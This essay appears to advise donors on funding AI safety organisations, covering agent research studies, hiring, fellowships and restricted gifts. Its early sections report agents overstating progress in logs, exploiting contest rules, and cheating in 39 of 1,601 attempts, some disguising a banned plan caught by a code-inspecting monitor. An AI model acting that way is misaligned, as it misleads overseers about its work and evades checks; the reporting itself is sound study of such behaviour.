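The tasks behind such estimates also tend to be tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares what agents can do in a given number of hours to the work of a new hire or outside contractor with little context, rather than that of an experienced professional. Three studies from the summer of 2026 tested agents on research itself.

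#### METR's expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent by its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget, and people are above it. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026. It made six runs with different models, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days, and gave each agent 32 high-end processors.

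Using its interviews and an AI model's ratings, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to achieve a 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The models' resulting horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two older models made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, whereas $10,000 of human work would buy about 4% by METR's estimate.

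The human rate is very uncertain, and METR shows how much the horizons depend on it:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 figure may well be too low. It leaves out computing and background work, such as the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. A higher human cost would make the agents look better by comparison.

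People still had to check which gains were real. The agents overstated their progress in their logs, so METR re-ran each claimed solution at least 40 times. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models usable, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". A few of the changes exploited the contest's rules, such as by stopping training as soon as the model being trained first reached the target.

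METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but doubts that a cheaper setup would change the results much. The test also covered only agents working alone. People using agents as tools might do considerably better, although METR's earlier work found that people sometimes do worse with agents than without them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

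#### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents did much better in a study from Anthropic in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on one processor, and read one another's results.

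The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. These ideas covered seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

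An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time, though the $960 excludes the cost of the processors.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose one method and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

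The study also shows how much supervision a team must set up before the agents start. Chen and colleagues validated each benchmark, hid one from the agents, and had a second AI model inspect the agents' code before every run. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some had tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating.

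#### Two attempts at whole papers

Both of those studies gave the agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead gave them research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate budget for processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

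The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests, and when AI reviewers criticised their work, they mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped.

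People intervened three times during the runs: to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a more readable paper. None of these interventions supplied the missing scientific judgement. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, had much the same outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, their criticisms were specific, and the agents' own AI reviewers had made many of the same ones.

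#### What this means for a staff shortage

The results seem to differ mainly because some work is easier to check. METR's risk report, based on models from early 2026, found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at work that needs strategic judgement.

When evaluators test a model's safety, agents can build a test and run it thousands of times, but a person has to decide whether the result means that the model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Adding agents would then produce more mistakes that are stated with confidence. This is an argument about future systems rather than a measurement,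 but it matters for evaluators now because others rely on their conclusions.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that extra credits can't solve the problem of an evaluator depending on a company's model to investigate that company. Its three investigators used roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI, according to Ottenheimer's summary of their report. Their analysis agents wrote over a thousand pages and often failed to bring out the important findings, yet the investigators had to rely on them substantially. The agents also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. Ottenheimer is a hostile reader, but he takes these admissions from the report itself.

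Agents may still relieve a shortage of researchers but create a shortage of money. Suppose they let one researcher in the example group run a project that used to need two. The 12 researchers could then run 12 projects, but the two managers can supervise only eight. If the agents also double each project's computing cost to $300,000, the group's $1.2 million pays for only four projects, fewer than the six it runs now. Another $1.2 million for computing, which would have been useless before, would now let the group run eight.

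### The costs of growing fast

Even if money can buy all these things, an organisation may be wise to buy them slowly. Interviewing and training take up the time of experienced staff, who are already scarce, and an organisation that hires in a hurry may later regret some of its hires.

In the example group, each hire takes about 200 hours of interviewing, from the earlier calculation. Suppose each new researcher also needs a day a week of an experienced colleague's time for six months, or about another 200 hours. Six hires would then take 2,400 hours. If only four of the group's 12 researchers are senior enough to do this, and each works 1,800 hours a year, six hires would take a third of their time for the year and twelve would take two-thirds.

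If the six recruits arrive halfway through the year on average and at first work at half speed, they contribute the equivalent of 1.5 researchers in that year. Hiring and training them takes up the equivalent of about 1.3. The group therefore gains almost nothing in the first year, and a donor who judged the gift after 12 months would think it had failed. In the second year, the group gains nearly six researchers' work, provided that the recruits stay.

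There is little evidence on how fast an organisation can grow before its work gets worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. It suggests that faster growth might be unsustainable, but says this is a guess. FAR.AI's plan to double its researchers within a year is slower than either. None of these examples includes a measure of the quality of the work, and the two faster-growing teams recommend grants, which is different work from research.

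METR has more reason than most groups to be cautious in hiring, because a weak evaluator could miss a dangerous behaviour or leak a company's secrets.

But a very high hiring standard also turns away people who would have done well, because even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, according to the review. An organisation can reduce both risks by offering more paid contracts before permanent jobs. It can also hire managers and operations staff before the researchers who will need them, which spreads the training over more people.

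Donors can help by committing money for two or three years, so that an organisation can spread out its hiring. They should also check what capacity it has already added. METR hired an experienced chief operating officer in 2026, so another gift towards management would probably do less there than at an organisation that has found a good manager but can't afford to hire them.

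## The case for funding the training of new staff

If METR uses a gift to outbid Redwood for a researcher, METR can run another project, but Redwood may have to drop one. When every organisation recruits from the same small pool, a donor who helps one of them hire is partly moving people between organisations. On this view, the donor does more by funding programmes that train students and people from other careers to work in AI safety, because these enlarge the pool.

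Better pay can also bring in staff, by drawing people out of technology companies. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, from early 2024, calls this a "pull" and training a "push". It estimated that the pull cost from $60,000 a year for a junior independent researcher to $1 million for someone with equity in OpenAI or Anthropic, while the push, through a short and cheap programme, cost $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. But an employer who pays the higher price usually gets someone with experience, whereas the camp produces beginners.

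### From a first course to a first job

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, sorts the field's training into four stages. Anyone can start with a reading group or a hackathon. Introductory courses, such as those run by the training charity BlueDot Impact, are easy to get into. Programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp then give people a first research project with a mentor. The most competitive stage is mainly full-time fellowships such as MATS and Astra, which most fellows hope will lead to a job.

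Applying to a fellowship takes a lot of work. Applicants to MATS fill in a general form, apply separately to the mentors they want to work with, and may then have to take a coding assessment and a work test. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged 22 hours on the MATS application and did not get an offer.

Fellows then spend a few months on a research project under their mentor. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, a research manager, housing, meals and travel. It set monthly rates for its autumn programme, its third of the year (MATS, 2026). Astra belongs to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts AI safety organisations. The fellowship lasts five months, according to *Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026), and Constellation publishes its monthly stipend and computing budget.

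| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $11,500 | about $18,400 | about $30,000 |
| Astra, for fellows who run experiments | 5 months | $42,000 | about $75,000 | about $117,000 |

The full cost of a place is higher because these totals leave out housing, offices and the programme's staff. Earlier stages are much cheaper. AI Safety Camp's organisers proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for roughly 100 participants, or $600 to $3,000 each.

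### How many people finish, and where they go

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rates come from the author's unpublished research. At MATS, one of the best-known programmes, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

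Acceptance rates like these make entry look harder than it is, because one person can apply to many programmes. If programmes that accept 3% of applications had admitted 2,250 fellows, they would have received 75,000 applications. If each applicant had sent five, there would have been 15,000 applicants, and 15% of them would have got a place.

The best-known figure for what happens afterwards also comes from MATS. Among alumni who graduated before 2025, MATS reports, 80% are "working directly in AI safety/security" and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives a similar figure, over 80%, for full-time AI safety work among Astra's first cohort. Christopher Clay reached about 80% as well when he looked at alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

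Clay's figure is weaker evidence than it seems. He used the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who listed their fellowship there, and people who left the field may be less likely to list it. He also had no formal definition of working in AI safety and says he was "eyeballing it a bit".

People counted as working in AI safety can be doing something other than a job at an organisation like METR. In December 2024 MATS reported on 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension of the programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD and 17% had not found employment. Only 6%, or about two people, had joined a technical safety organisation. Some of the others have probably found such jobs since. Still, a donor who wants to relieve a staff shortage at independent evaluators should ask what share of fellows join technical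 safety organisations, rather than what share work in AI safety.

The 80% figure also can't hold for everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026 unless the field is growing very fast. In the comments on a post about grantmaking, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from older estimates that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought this was too low, partly because it missed company staff and academics. But even if the field had 3,000 people, it would have to grow by more than half in a year to employ 80% of this year's fellows, or 1,600 to 2,000 people. Employers report that they can't absorb juniors at anywhere near that rate. The less prestigious programmes probably do considerably worse than MATS.

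Some of those who do stay will work for AI companies, and a donor who funds training can't choose who hires the trainees. Clay estimated that about 30 of the alumni, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, where they may be speeding up the technology. By his rough count, most of those still in AI safety worked for nonprofits.

### What fellows would have done without the programme

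People who apply to an AI safety fellowship already want to work in AI safety, so many would have found a way in without it. The number a donor needs is the difference the programme made:

cost per added researcher = cost of a place ÷ (share in the field afterwards − share who would have been there anyway)

The best evidence on that difference is Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp, which the camp's organisers commissioned. Arb followed 101 people who had attended three online camps. It found that 21 had published research on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before, excluding work from the camp itself. It then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed, and Arb gave 5–10% as its estimate of that share.

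Arb also surveyed participants. Of the 24 who replied, 17 worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, but only four thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them started. So 71% of respondents can be doing some work on AI safety even if the camp made the difference for only 5–10% of participants. The effect may be even smaller. If the camp changed nothing for those who didn't reply, it was pivotal for four people out of 249, or 1.6%, and at the higher budget each new researcher would have cost nearly $190,000 rather than $30,000.

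These results don't apply directly to MATS or Astra. Full-time fellows get far more help than people at a short online camp, which should make the effect larger. But the fellowships also choose people with stronger records, who are more likely to have succeeded anyway. The next table assumes that 80% of fellows work in the field afterwards and includes only the published stipend and computing costs, so the real figures would be higher.

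| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost per added researcher, MATS (summer) | Cost per added researcher, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $67,500 | $292,500 |
| 60% | $135,000 | $585,000 |
| 75% | $540,000 | $2,340,000 |

The estimates in the table vary eightfold, depending on a number that nobody has measured. At the top of the table, a MATS place looks like good value compared with the roughly $324,000 that Forethought budgets per staff member per year. At the bottom, it looks like good value only if the researcher stays for several years.

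The formula leaves out two benefits of fellowships, which are the research that fellows do during the programme and the value of making someone better at a job they would have got anyway. It also leaves out the cost of training some people twice, since 11% of fellows in Clay's data went on to another fellowship. One reader of his post thought this reasonable, because some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

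Training can also help its graduates without adding to the field's capacity. In an alumni survey cited in an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional connections. A stronger CV may only help a graduate get a post that another suitable candidate would have filled.

### Why trained juniors and unfilled jobs exist together

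In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed. He concluded that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore turn down promising juniors and look for people who need almost no supervision.

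Suppose the field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It then has room for 300 juniors, whether fellowships train 500 people a year or 5,000. Another senior researcher who can supervise would fill one post and make room for three more juniors, while another junior would have to wait for a place.

Employers also want strong evidence about each candidate, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. Teichman found that they rely most on having worked with the person or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. Fellowships supply this evidence, since a mentor watches a fellow work for months. But some employers told him that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

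Progress in AI may be making the problem worse. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it without question. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions.

Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and the interviewees' forecasts may not come true. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, he said they hadn't formally checked. MATS also has an interest in the subject, and the report ends with a request for donations. But his main finding does little to promote training more juniors. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, which draws on conversations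 with more than ten hiring managers, supports that finding. These managers struggled to find people who could own and lead work independently.

Training programmes also use some of the scarce supervision. MATS takes mentors from METR, Redwood and Apollo, among others, and the time they spend with fellows is taken from their own teams. A mentor's employer gets some of that time back if it hires the fellow, because the mentoring has in effect been a long trial.

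### Which training to fund

If the main shortage is of supervisors, a gift that funds ordinary junior places should do less good than one that helps someone become a supervisor sooner. Junior places still have some value, because a few fellows can lead research early and others go into government or universities, where AI safety organisations don't have to supervise them. Most of the senior researchers of 2030 will also come from today's juniors, but only if somebody employs them in the meantime.

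More money may not produce more junior places. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, presumably because they think too few applicants meet their standard. MATS already has a large grant from Coefficient Giving and doesn't seem to be short of mentors either, since it accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme. Before giving, a donor can ask a programme whether it left places empty last time and how many more fellows it would take with another $100,000.

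The best case is for bringing in mid-career researchers who have led teams elsewhere. Advisory services such as Successif and High Impact Professionals help experienced people move into the field, but the same review finds no programme that does this on a large scale. Existing fellowships can be hard for such people to afford. Someone who earns $200,000 a year gives up about $16,700 a month to join MATS, whose autumn stipend was $5,000 a month. Making up the difference for ten weeks would cost about $27,000. This would nearly double the published cost of the place, but would be worth it if the person went on to supervise three juniors. But even an experienced manager may need a year or more to learn enough about AI safety to judge other people's research.

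Research managers can also help existing supervisors support more people. A programme that trained 20 of them would help many employers at once, rather than the single organisation that benefits when it hires its own. However, MATS provides every fellow with a research manager, so a gift that expands junior fellowships also increases competition for research managers.

Training for operations staff and other generalists has lagged behind training for researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (Clay, August 2025) argued that this shortfall creates unnecessary barriers. Employers want generalists who know the field, but people usually learn about it through fellowships that select for research skill. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes six months of effort that had produced some promising leads but no contracted work.

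Two programmes now try to fill this gap. In summer 2026, Constellation launched the Generator Residency, a three-month in-person programme for generalists. That autumn, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders. Both are too new to have much of a track record. They may be a good choice for a donor willing to give on the strength of the argument, without data on outcomes.

Information security is a neglected subject with better evidence of demand. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills, yet very few programmes train people for AI security. Independent organisations need these skills too, as the theft from METR showed. However, AI companies would probably hire many of the graduates, and the review adds that AI's growing skill at hacking could change what the work requires.

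The case for paying to train founders is that new organisations might employ the people who finish fellowships if existing ones can't grow fast enough. Apollo itself came out of MATS. But a new organisation needs at least one person who can set its direction, and who may have been supervising juniors elsewhere. The same review found no solid evidence that the field lacks founders. Its author guesses that a few dozen organisations at most start each year and that perhaps only a few of them achieve much. On present evidence, I would not rank training founders above training mid-career staff.

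### The complaint from rejected applicants

Many people who have tried to enter the field doubt that it is short of talent, because they see organisations publicly appeal for staff and then turn away thousands of applicants. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that his employer had extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied. The following month, a commenter posted the rejection letter for these jobs, which gave the number of applications as over 1,500.

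The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he no longer urges suitable friends to answer such appeals, because thousands of very smart people apply and the organisation wants none of them. An angrier, anonymous commenter wrote that job advertisements encourage people to apply even if they doubt that they are qualified, although employers do not intend to consider most of them. The commenter argued that an organisation is not "actually talent-constrained" if it leaves an important post empty when it has even one qualified applicant.

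Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient Giving doesn't hire below a high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce, and often finds fewer people above the bar in a hiring round than it wanted. He wrote that some senior and specialist roles need several years of experience, while generalist grantmaking roles often suit people straight from university, and he named colleagues hired that early who did well. He added that his team can take on only so many such people before it needs more experienced managers. Teichman found the same shortage of managers in research organisations, and it explains how an employer can have 1,500 applicants and still be short of staff.

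Employers may not have set their hiring bar in the right place. Some commenters asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire more managers, or accept slightly weaker candidates, if the alternative was to leave millions of dollars unspent for a year. Employers may also be looking for the wrong things. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thinks many organisations can't define what they need, so they write poor job descriptions and screen candidates badly.

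The applicants are right that the process wastes their time. If 500 unsuccessful applicants each spend 22 hours on a fellowship application, as yeedrag did, together they lose 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Many programmes then send every rejected applicant the same letter, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, so those who nearly got a place never find out. Some programmes do better. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter, and the Horizon Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

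A donor could help other programmes do the same, or pay for a shared list of people who narrowly missed a place. Programmes could also use the list to compare, two years later, the people just above a fellowship's cut-off with those just below it. If both groups were doing equally well, the fellowship would have made little difference to the people it narrowly accepted. If the rejected group had mostly left the field but did well in whatever work they found, the programmes would have reason to think their bar was too high.

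## Unrestricted gifts and gifts for a single project

A donor who has chosen an organisation still has to decide whether to restrict how it may spend the gift. Small donors often do not have this choice. METR, for example, recommends giving through every.org, a platform that combines people's donations and passes them on as unrestricted money. Donors do have a choice when a gift is large enough to negotiate over, and the rating service Charity Navigator suggests that donor and charity then agree on something specific that both want, such as research outside the charity's existing programme.

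### The case for a project gift

A donor who pays for one project knows what it should produce and can check later whether it did. If the result is published, it is easier to decide whether to give again. An unrestricted gift of $300,000 to a group that spends $6 million a year pays for 5% of everything the group does, so the donor can only judge the organisation as a whole.

Leaders may also undervalue some useful work. An evaluator might put off repeating its own earlier experiments because new ones attract more attention, or avoid a study that would annoy a company whose models it needs to test. A donor without those interests can pay for the work. A donor with specialist knowledge, such as ten years' experience in computer security, may also see a weakness in an evaluation that the staff have missed.

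The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three rounds. He argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that large funders have probably already paid for the best opportunities that anyone can recognise. The remaining opportunities that look good on paper are often ones that other funders chose not to support fully. A donor who knows people doing good work, and knows why funders have missed them, can do better. He encourages donors to fund projects that are held back only by a lack of money, especially if nobody has asked for the money.

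A project gift can also go to people outside the organisation. A donor might pay a university group to repeat one of METR's studies, or a security firm to test an evaluator's computer systems. The evaluator doesn't have to hire anyone, and readers may trust the results more because the outside team doesn't work for the evaluator.

### The case for an unrestricted gift

The people who run an organisation usually know better than a donor what is limiting it. The example group with 12 researchers may need a second manager or larger cash reserves, even if it seems from outside to need money for a seventh project. An unrestricted gift can fund whichever it needs.

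Unrestricted money also suits permanent jobs. A one-year project gift pays for a one-year job, and few people will leave a permanent post at an AI company to take it. The group could promise a permanent job anyway, but would then have to pay the second year's salary from its other funds.

Plans can also change, as when the Hugging Face investigation took people at METR and Redwood away from the work they had planned. If restricted gifts had paid for the planned work, METR and Redwood would have had to ask the donors' permission or find other money for the salaries. Permission is not always enough. CCCC, a Canadian association of Christian charities, describes a case in which a school wanted to spend two scholarship gifts on a new building, and the court refused even though all the donors agreed. A donor can reduce this risk by writing into the agreement that the organisation may redirect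 the money if its plans change.

Restrictions also take up staff time. In advice to professional associations, Finley recommends keeping restricted money separate from other funds and declining a restricted gift that would be an undue burden. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Gift Horse or Trojan Horse* proposes a general law that the more restricted a gift is, the less it benefits the recipient financially and the more it draws on the recipient's capacity. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it could plausibly hold for small gifts. If ten donors each give a restricted $30,000 and ask for 20 hours of reporting, the group spends 200 hours on reports, about as long as it needs to hire a researcher.

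Having to justify their work repeatedly may also change what researchers do. Zvi thinks they drift towards projects that funders can easily understand, and that this has greatly damaged academic science. He has a stake in this, since anonymous donors support his own writing with almost no conditions.

### When every researcher is already busy

When a group is short of staff, a gift for a single project can move researchers from a better project to a worse one. Suppose the example group's director scores each of its 20 possible projects by how much good it would do. The six that are running score 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. A donor gives $300,000 for the ninth project on the list, which scores 35. Because all 12 researchers are busy, the group can start it only by taking two of them off the project that scores 50.

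The gift then adds only the difference in value between the two projects. By the director's scores, the group's total output falls from 450 to 435. If the donor thinks the ninth project deserves 80 and agrees with the other scores, the gift adds 30 points at $10,000 each. It would appear to add 80 points at $3,750 each in a report that listed only what the gift paid for.

| What the gift pays for | Where the researchers come from | Points gained | Points lost | Net effect |
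|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth project, by the director's score | The sixth project | 35 | 50 | −15 |
| Ninth project, by the donor's score | The sixth project | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| Ninth project, by the donor's score | A university | 80 | 0 | +80 |
| A project that is already running | They already work on it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching projects makes the result worse. If the sixth project is half finished, its two researchers could complete it in six months. Moving them now wastes the six months they have already spent, unless someone returns to the project later. They also need time to learn the new subject.

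The table doesn't show what happens to the money. The group had already budgeted for the sixth project, including the two researchers' salaries. When the researchers move, that money moves with them, so the donor's $300,000 replaces money the group would have spent anyway. The donor has therefore changed the group's plan and, in effect, also made an unrestricted gift. If the group can't hire, the spare $300,000 stays in the bank for now.

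The donor might therefore get the ninth project done without a gift, by giving the director good reasons to think it deserves more than 35. If the director still disagrees after hearing them, the donor should ask whether the director knows something the donor doesn't.

A director who has plenty of money but few staff also has little reason to accept a gift restricted to one project. For METR, $300,000 would hardly make up for giving up a better project. A poorer organisation might agree because it needs the money to pay next year's salaries. Project gifts therefore have the most influence over organisations that are short of money, and can also do the most harm there if the donor chooses badly.

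### Projects that bring their own staff or need only equipment

A project gift avoids this problem if it pays for people who aren't already on the staff. In the table's third case, the $300,000 might pay for two university researchers at $75,000 each and $150,000 of computing, while the group's 12 researchers stay on their current projects. But the new project still needs a manager's time. The group has room for a seventh project if it has two managers, but with only one it would have to stop another project.

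The outside researchers must also be people who would otherwise have done less useful work. If the university group would have spent the year on equally good AI safety research, the donor has again bought only the difference between two projects. That difference is more likely to be large if the researchers come from another field, such as security engineering or statistics, but it is harder to involve them in confidential evaluations than in research on public models.

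Other projects have enough staff but lack something that money buys quickly. If two researchers are waiting for $50,000 of computing, a gift restricted to that computing lets them continue without taking anyone off other work. Experiments that need many outside participants are similar. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. To enlarge such a trial, an organisation mainly has to recruit more programmers, though its own researchers would have more results to check.

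An unrestricted gift could pay for all of these things. A project gift is better only if the organisation would otherwise spend the money on something the donor values less. Before restricting a gift, a donor can ask who would work on the project, what they would otherwise be doing, and what the organisation would do with the same sum if it were unrestricted.

### When a restriction changes nothing

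The last row of the table raises a different problem. If a donor gives $300,000 for a project on which the group already planned to spend $1 million, the group can spend the gift on the project and take the remaining $700,000 from its own funds. This obeys the restriction but leaves the group with $300,000 of its own money to spend on something else.

This is normal and honest financial management. Dartmouth's *Restricted Funds Management Policy* strongly encourages staff to spend restricted gifts before unrestricted money for the same purpose. *Four Types of Restricted Funds*, a guide to nonprofit finance, calls restricted money "fungible" when it covers costs the nonprofit would have had anyway.

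*Cost-effectiveness of restricted donations* models the effect by assuming that an organisation moves its unrestricted money around to keep each project's share of spending as close as possible to what it was. If the group has *F* dollars of unrestricted money, would spend a fraction *f* of its funds on the project, and receives a restricted gift of *G*, then the project gets whichever is larger:

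project spending = max(*f* × (*F* + *G*), *G*)

The first term is what the project would have received from an unrestricted gift of the same size. The restriction matters only if *G* is larger than that. For the group that spends $6 million a year:

| Planned spending on the project | Gift | Project spending if the gift is unrestricted | Project spending if the gift is restricted | Difference made by the restriction |
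|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | $1.05 million | $1.05 million | None |
| $1 million | $2 million | $1.33 million | $2 million | $670,000 |
| None | $300,000 | None | $300,000 | $300,000 |

In the first row, the donor restricts $300,000 to the project, but the project gains $50,000 and the rest of the group gains $250,000. For a project with this share of spending, a restriction has an effect only when the gift exceeds $1.2 million.

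That threshold applies to all restricted gifts for the project combined. If ten donors each restrict $300,000 to it, the first few gifts free up other money and the later ones force the organisation to spend more on the project. A restriction also matters more at an organisation that gets almost all its money from project grants, because it has little unrestricted money to move.

GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, guessed that restricting a gift to a large charity with several programmes rarely changes what the charity does, and that the gift usually expands whatever the charity wants to expand. A 30-person evaluator has fewer programmes, but the same reasoning probably applies to most gifts it gets from individuals. Since METR thinks each of its three main workstreams can use millions of dollars, restricting $50,000 to one of them would almost certainly make no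 difference.

Some donors try to avoid this problem by funding only projects that would stop without them. Zvi objects that this rewards organisations for putting their best work at risk and punishes those that protect it. An organisation that understands its donors would use unrestricted money for its weaker projects and present its strongest one as unfunded. This can be hard for a donor to detect, since both the budget and the appeal would be accurate.

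A restriction therefore has the least effect on work the leaders already want to do and the most on work they would otherwise leave undone. At a fully staffed organisation, though, the second kind of work takes researchers away from something the leaders rank higher.

### Evidence from outside AI safety

Nobody has tested the two kinds of gift on AI safety organisations. The best evidence that freedom helps researchers comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two funders of American biomedical research. The typical project grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, lasted three years, set out what the scientist would deliver and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, chose "people, not projects". It usually appointed scientists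 for five years and renewed them at least once. If it did not renew an appointment, it kept paying for another two years.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied on other funders, especially NIH. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

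By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, as one would expect of people taking larger risks. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments.

HHMI's judges may have been good at picking scientists who were already about to do something new. HHMI also gave them generous budgets and detailed criticism from leading scientists. Per dollar, HHMI's scientists published no more papers than scientists with NIH grants. The study therefore supports the combination of long, flexible and well-informed funding, but can't show how much the lack of a fixed project contributed.

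For an evaluator such as METR, the finding is most relevant to inventing new methods, where one great success, like METR's chart of task lengths, can make up for several failures. It is much less relevant to reviewing a company's risk report by a deadline, where a failure may mean that the reviewers missed a danger. A donor who expects AI to change greatly in the next three years may not want to wait five years for a result.

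The largest body of evidence on unrestricted gifts concerns those of MacKenzie Scott, an American philanthropist who gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations in five years. She put no restrictions on how they spent the money and few, if any, on when. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies donors, published three yearly reports on the recipients. For the first report, 277 of more than 700 organisations responded, and nearly 90% of those said Scott's gift was their largest unrestricted donation ever, according to Fortune (2022).

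Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 813 organisations, 43% of those they invited, for their final report, *Breaking the Mold*. The median recipient had 50 staff, and the median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget the previous year. About two-thirds of recipients used the money to add staff, typically two people, and nearly all of those recipients kept the new posts. Nearly 40% of leaders planned to stay in their jobs longer because of the gift, which could matter a good deal to an organisation that struggles to replace people.

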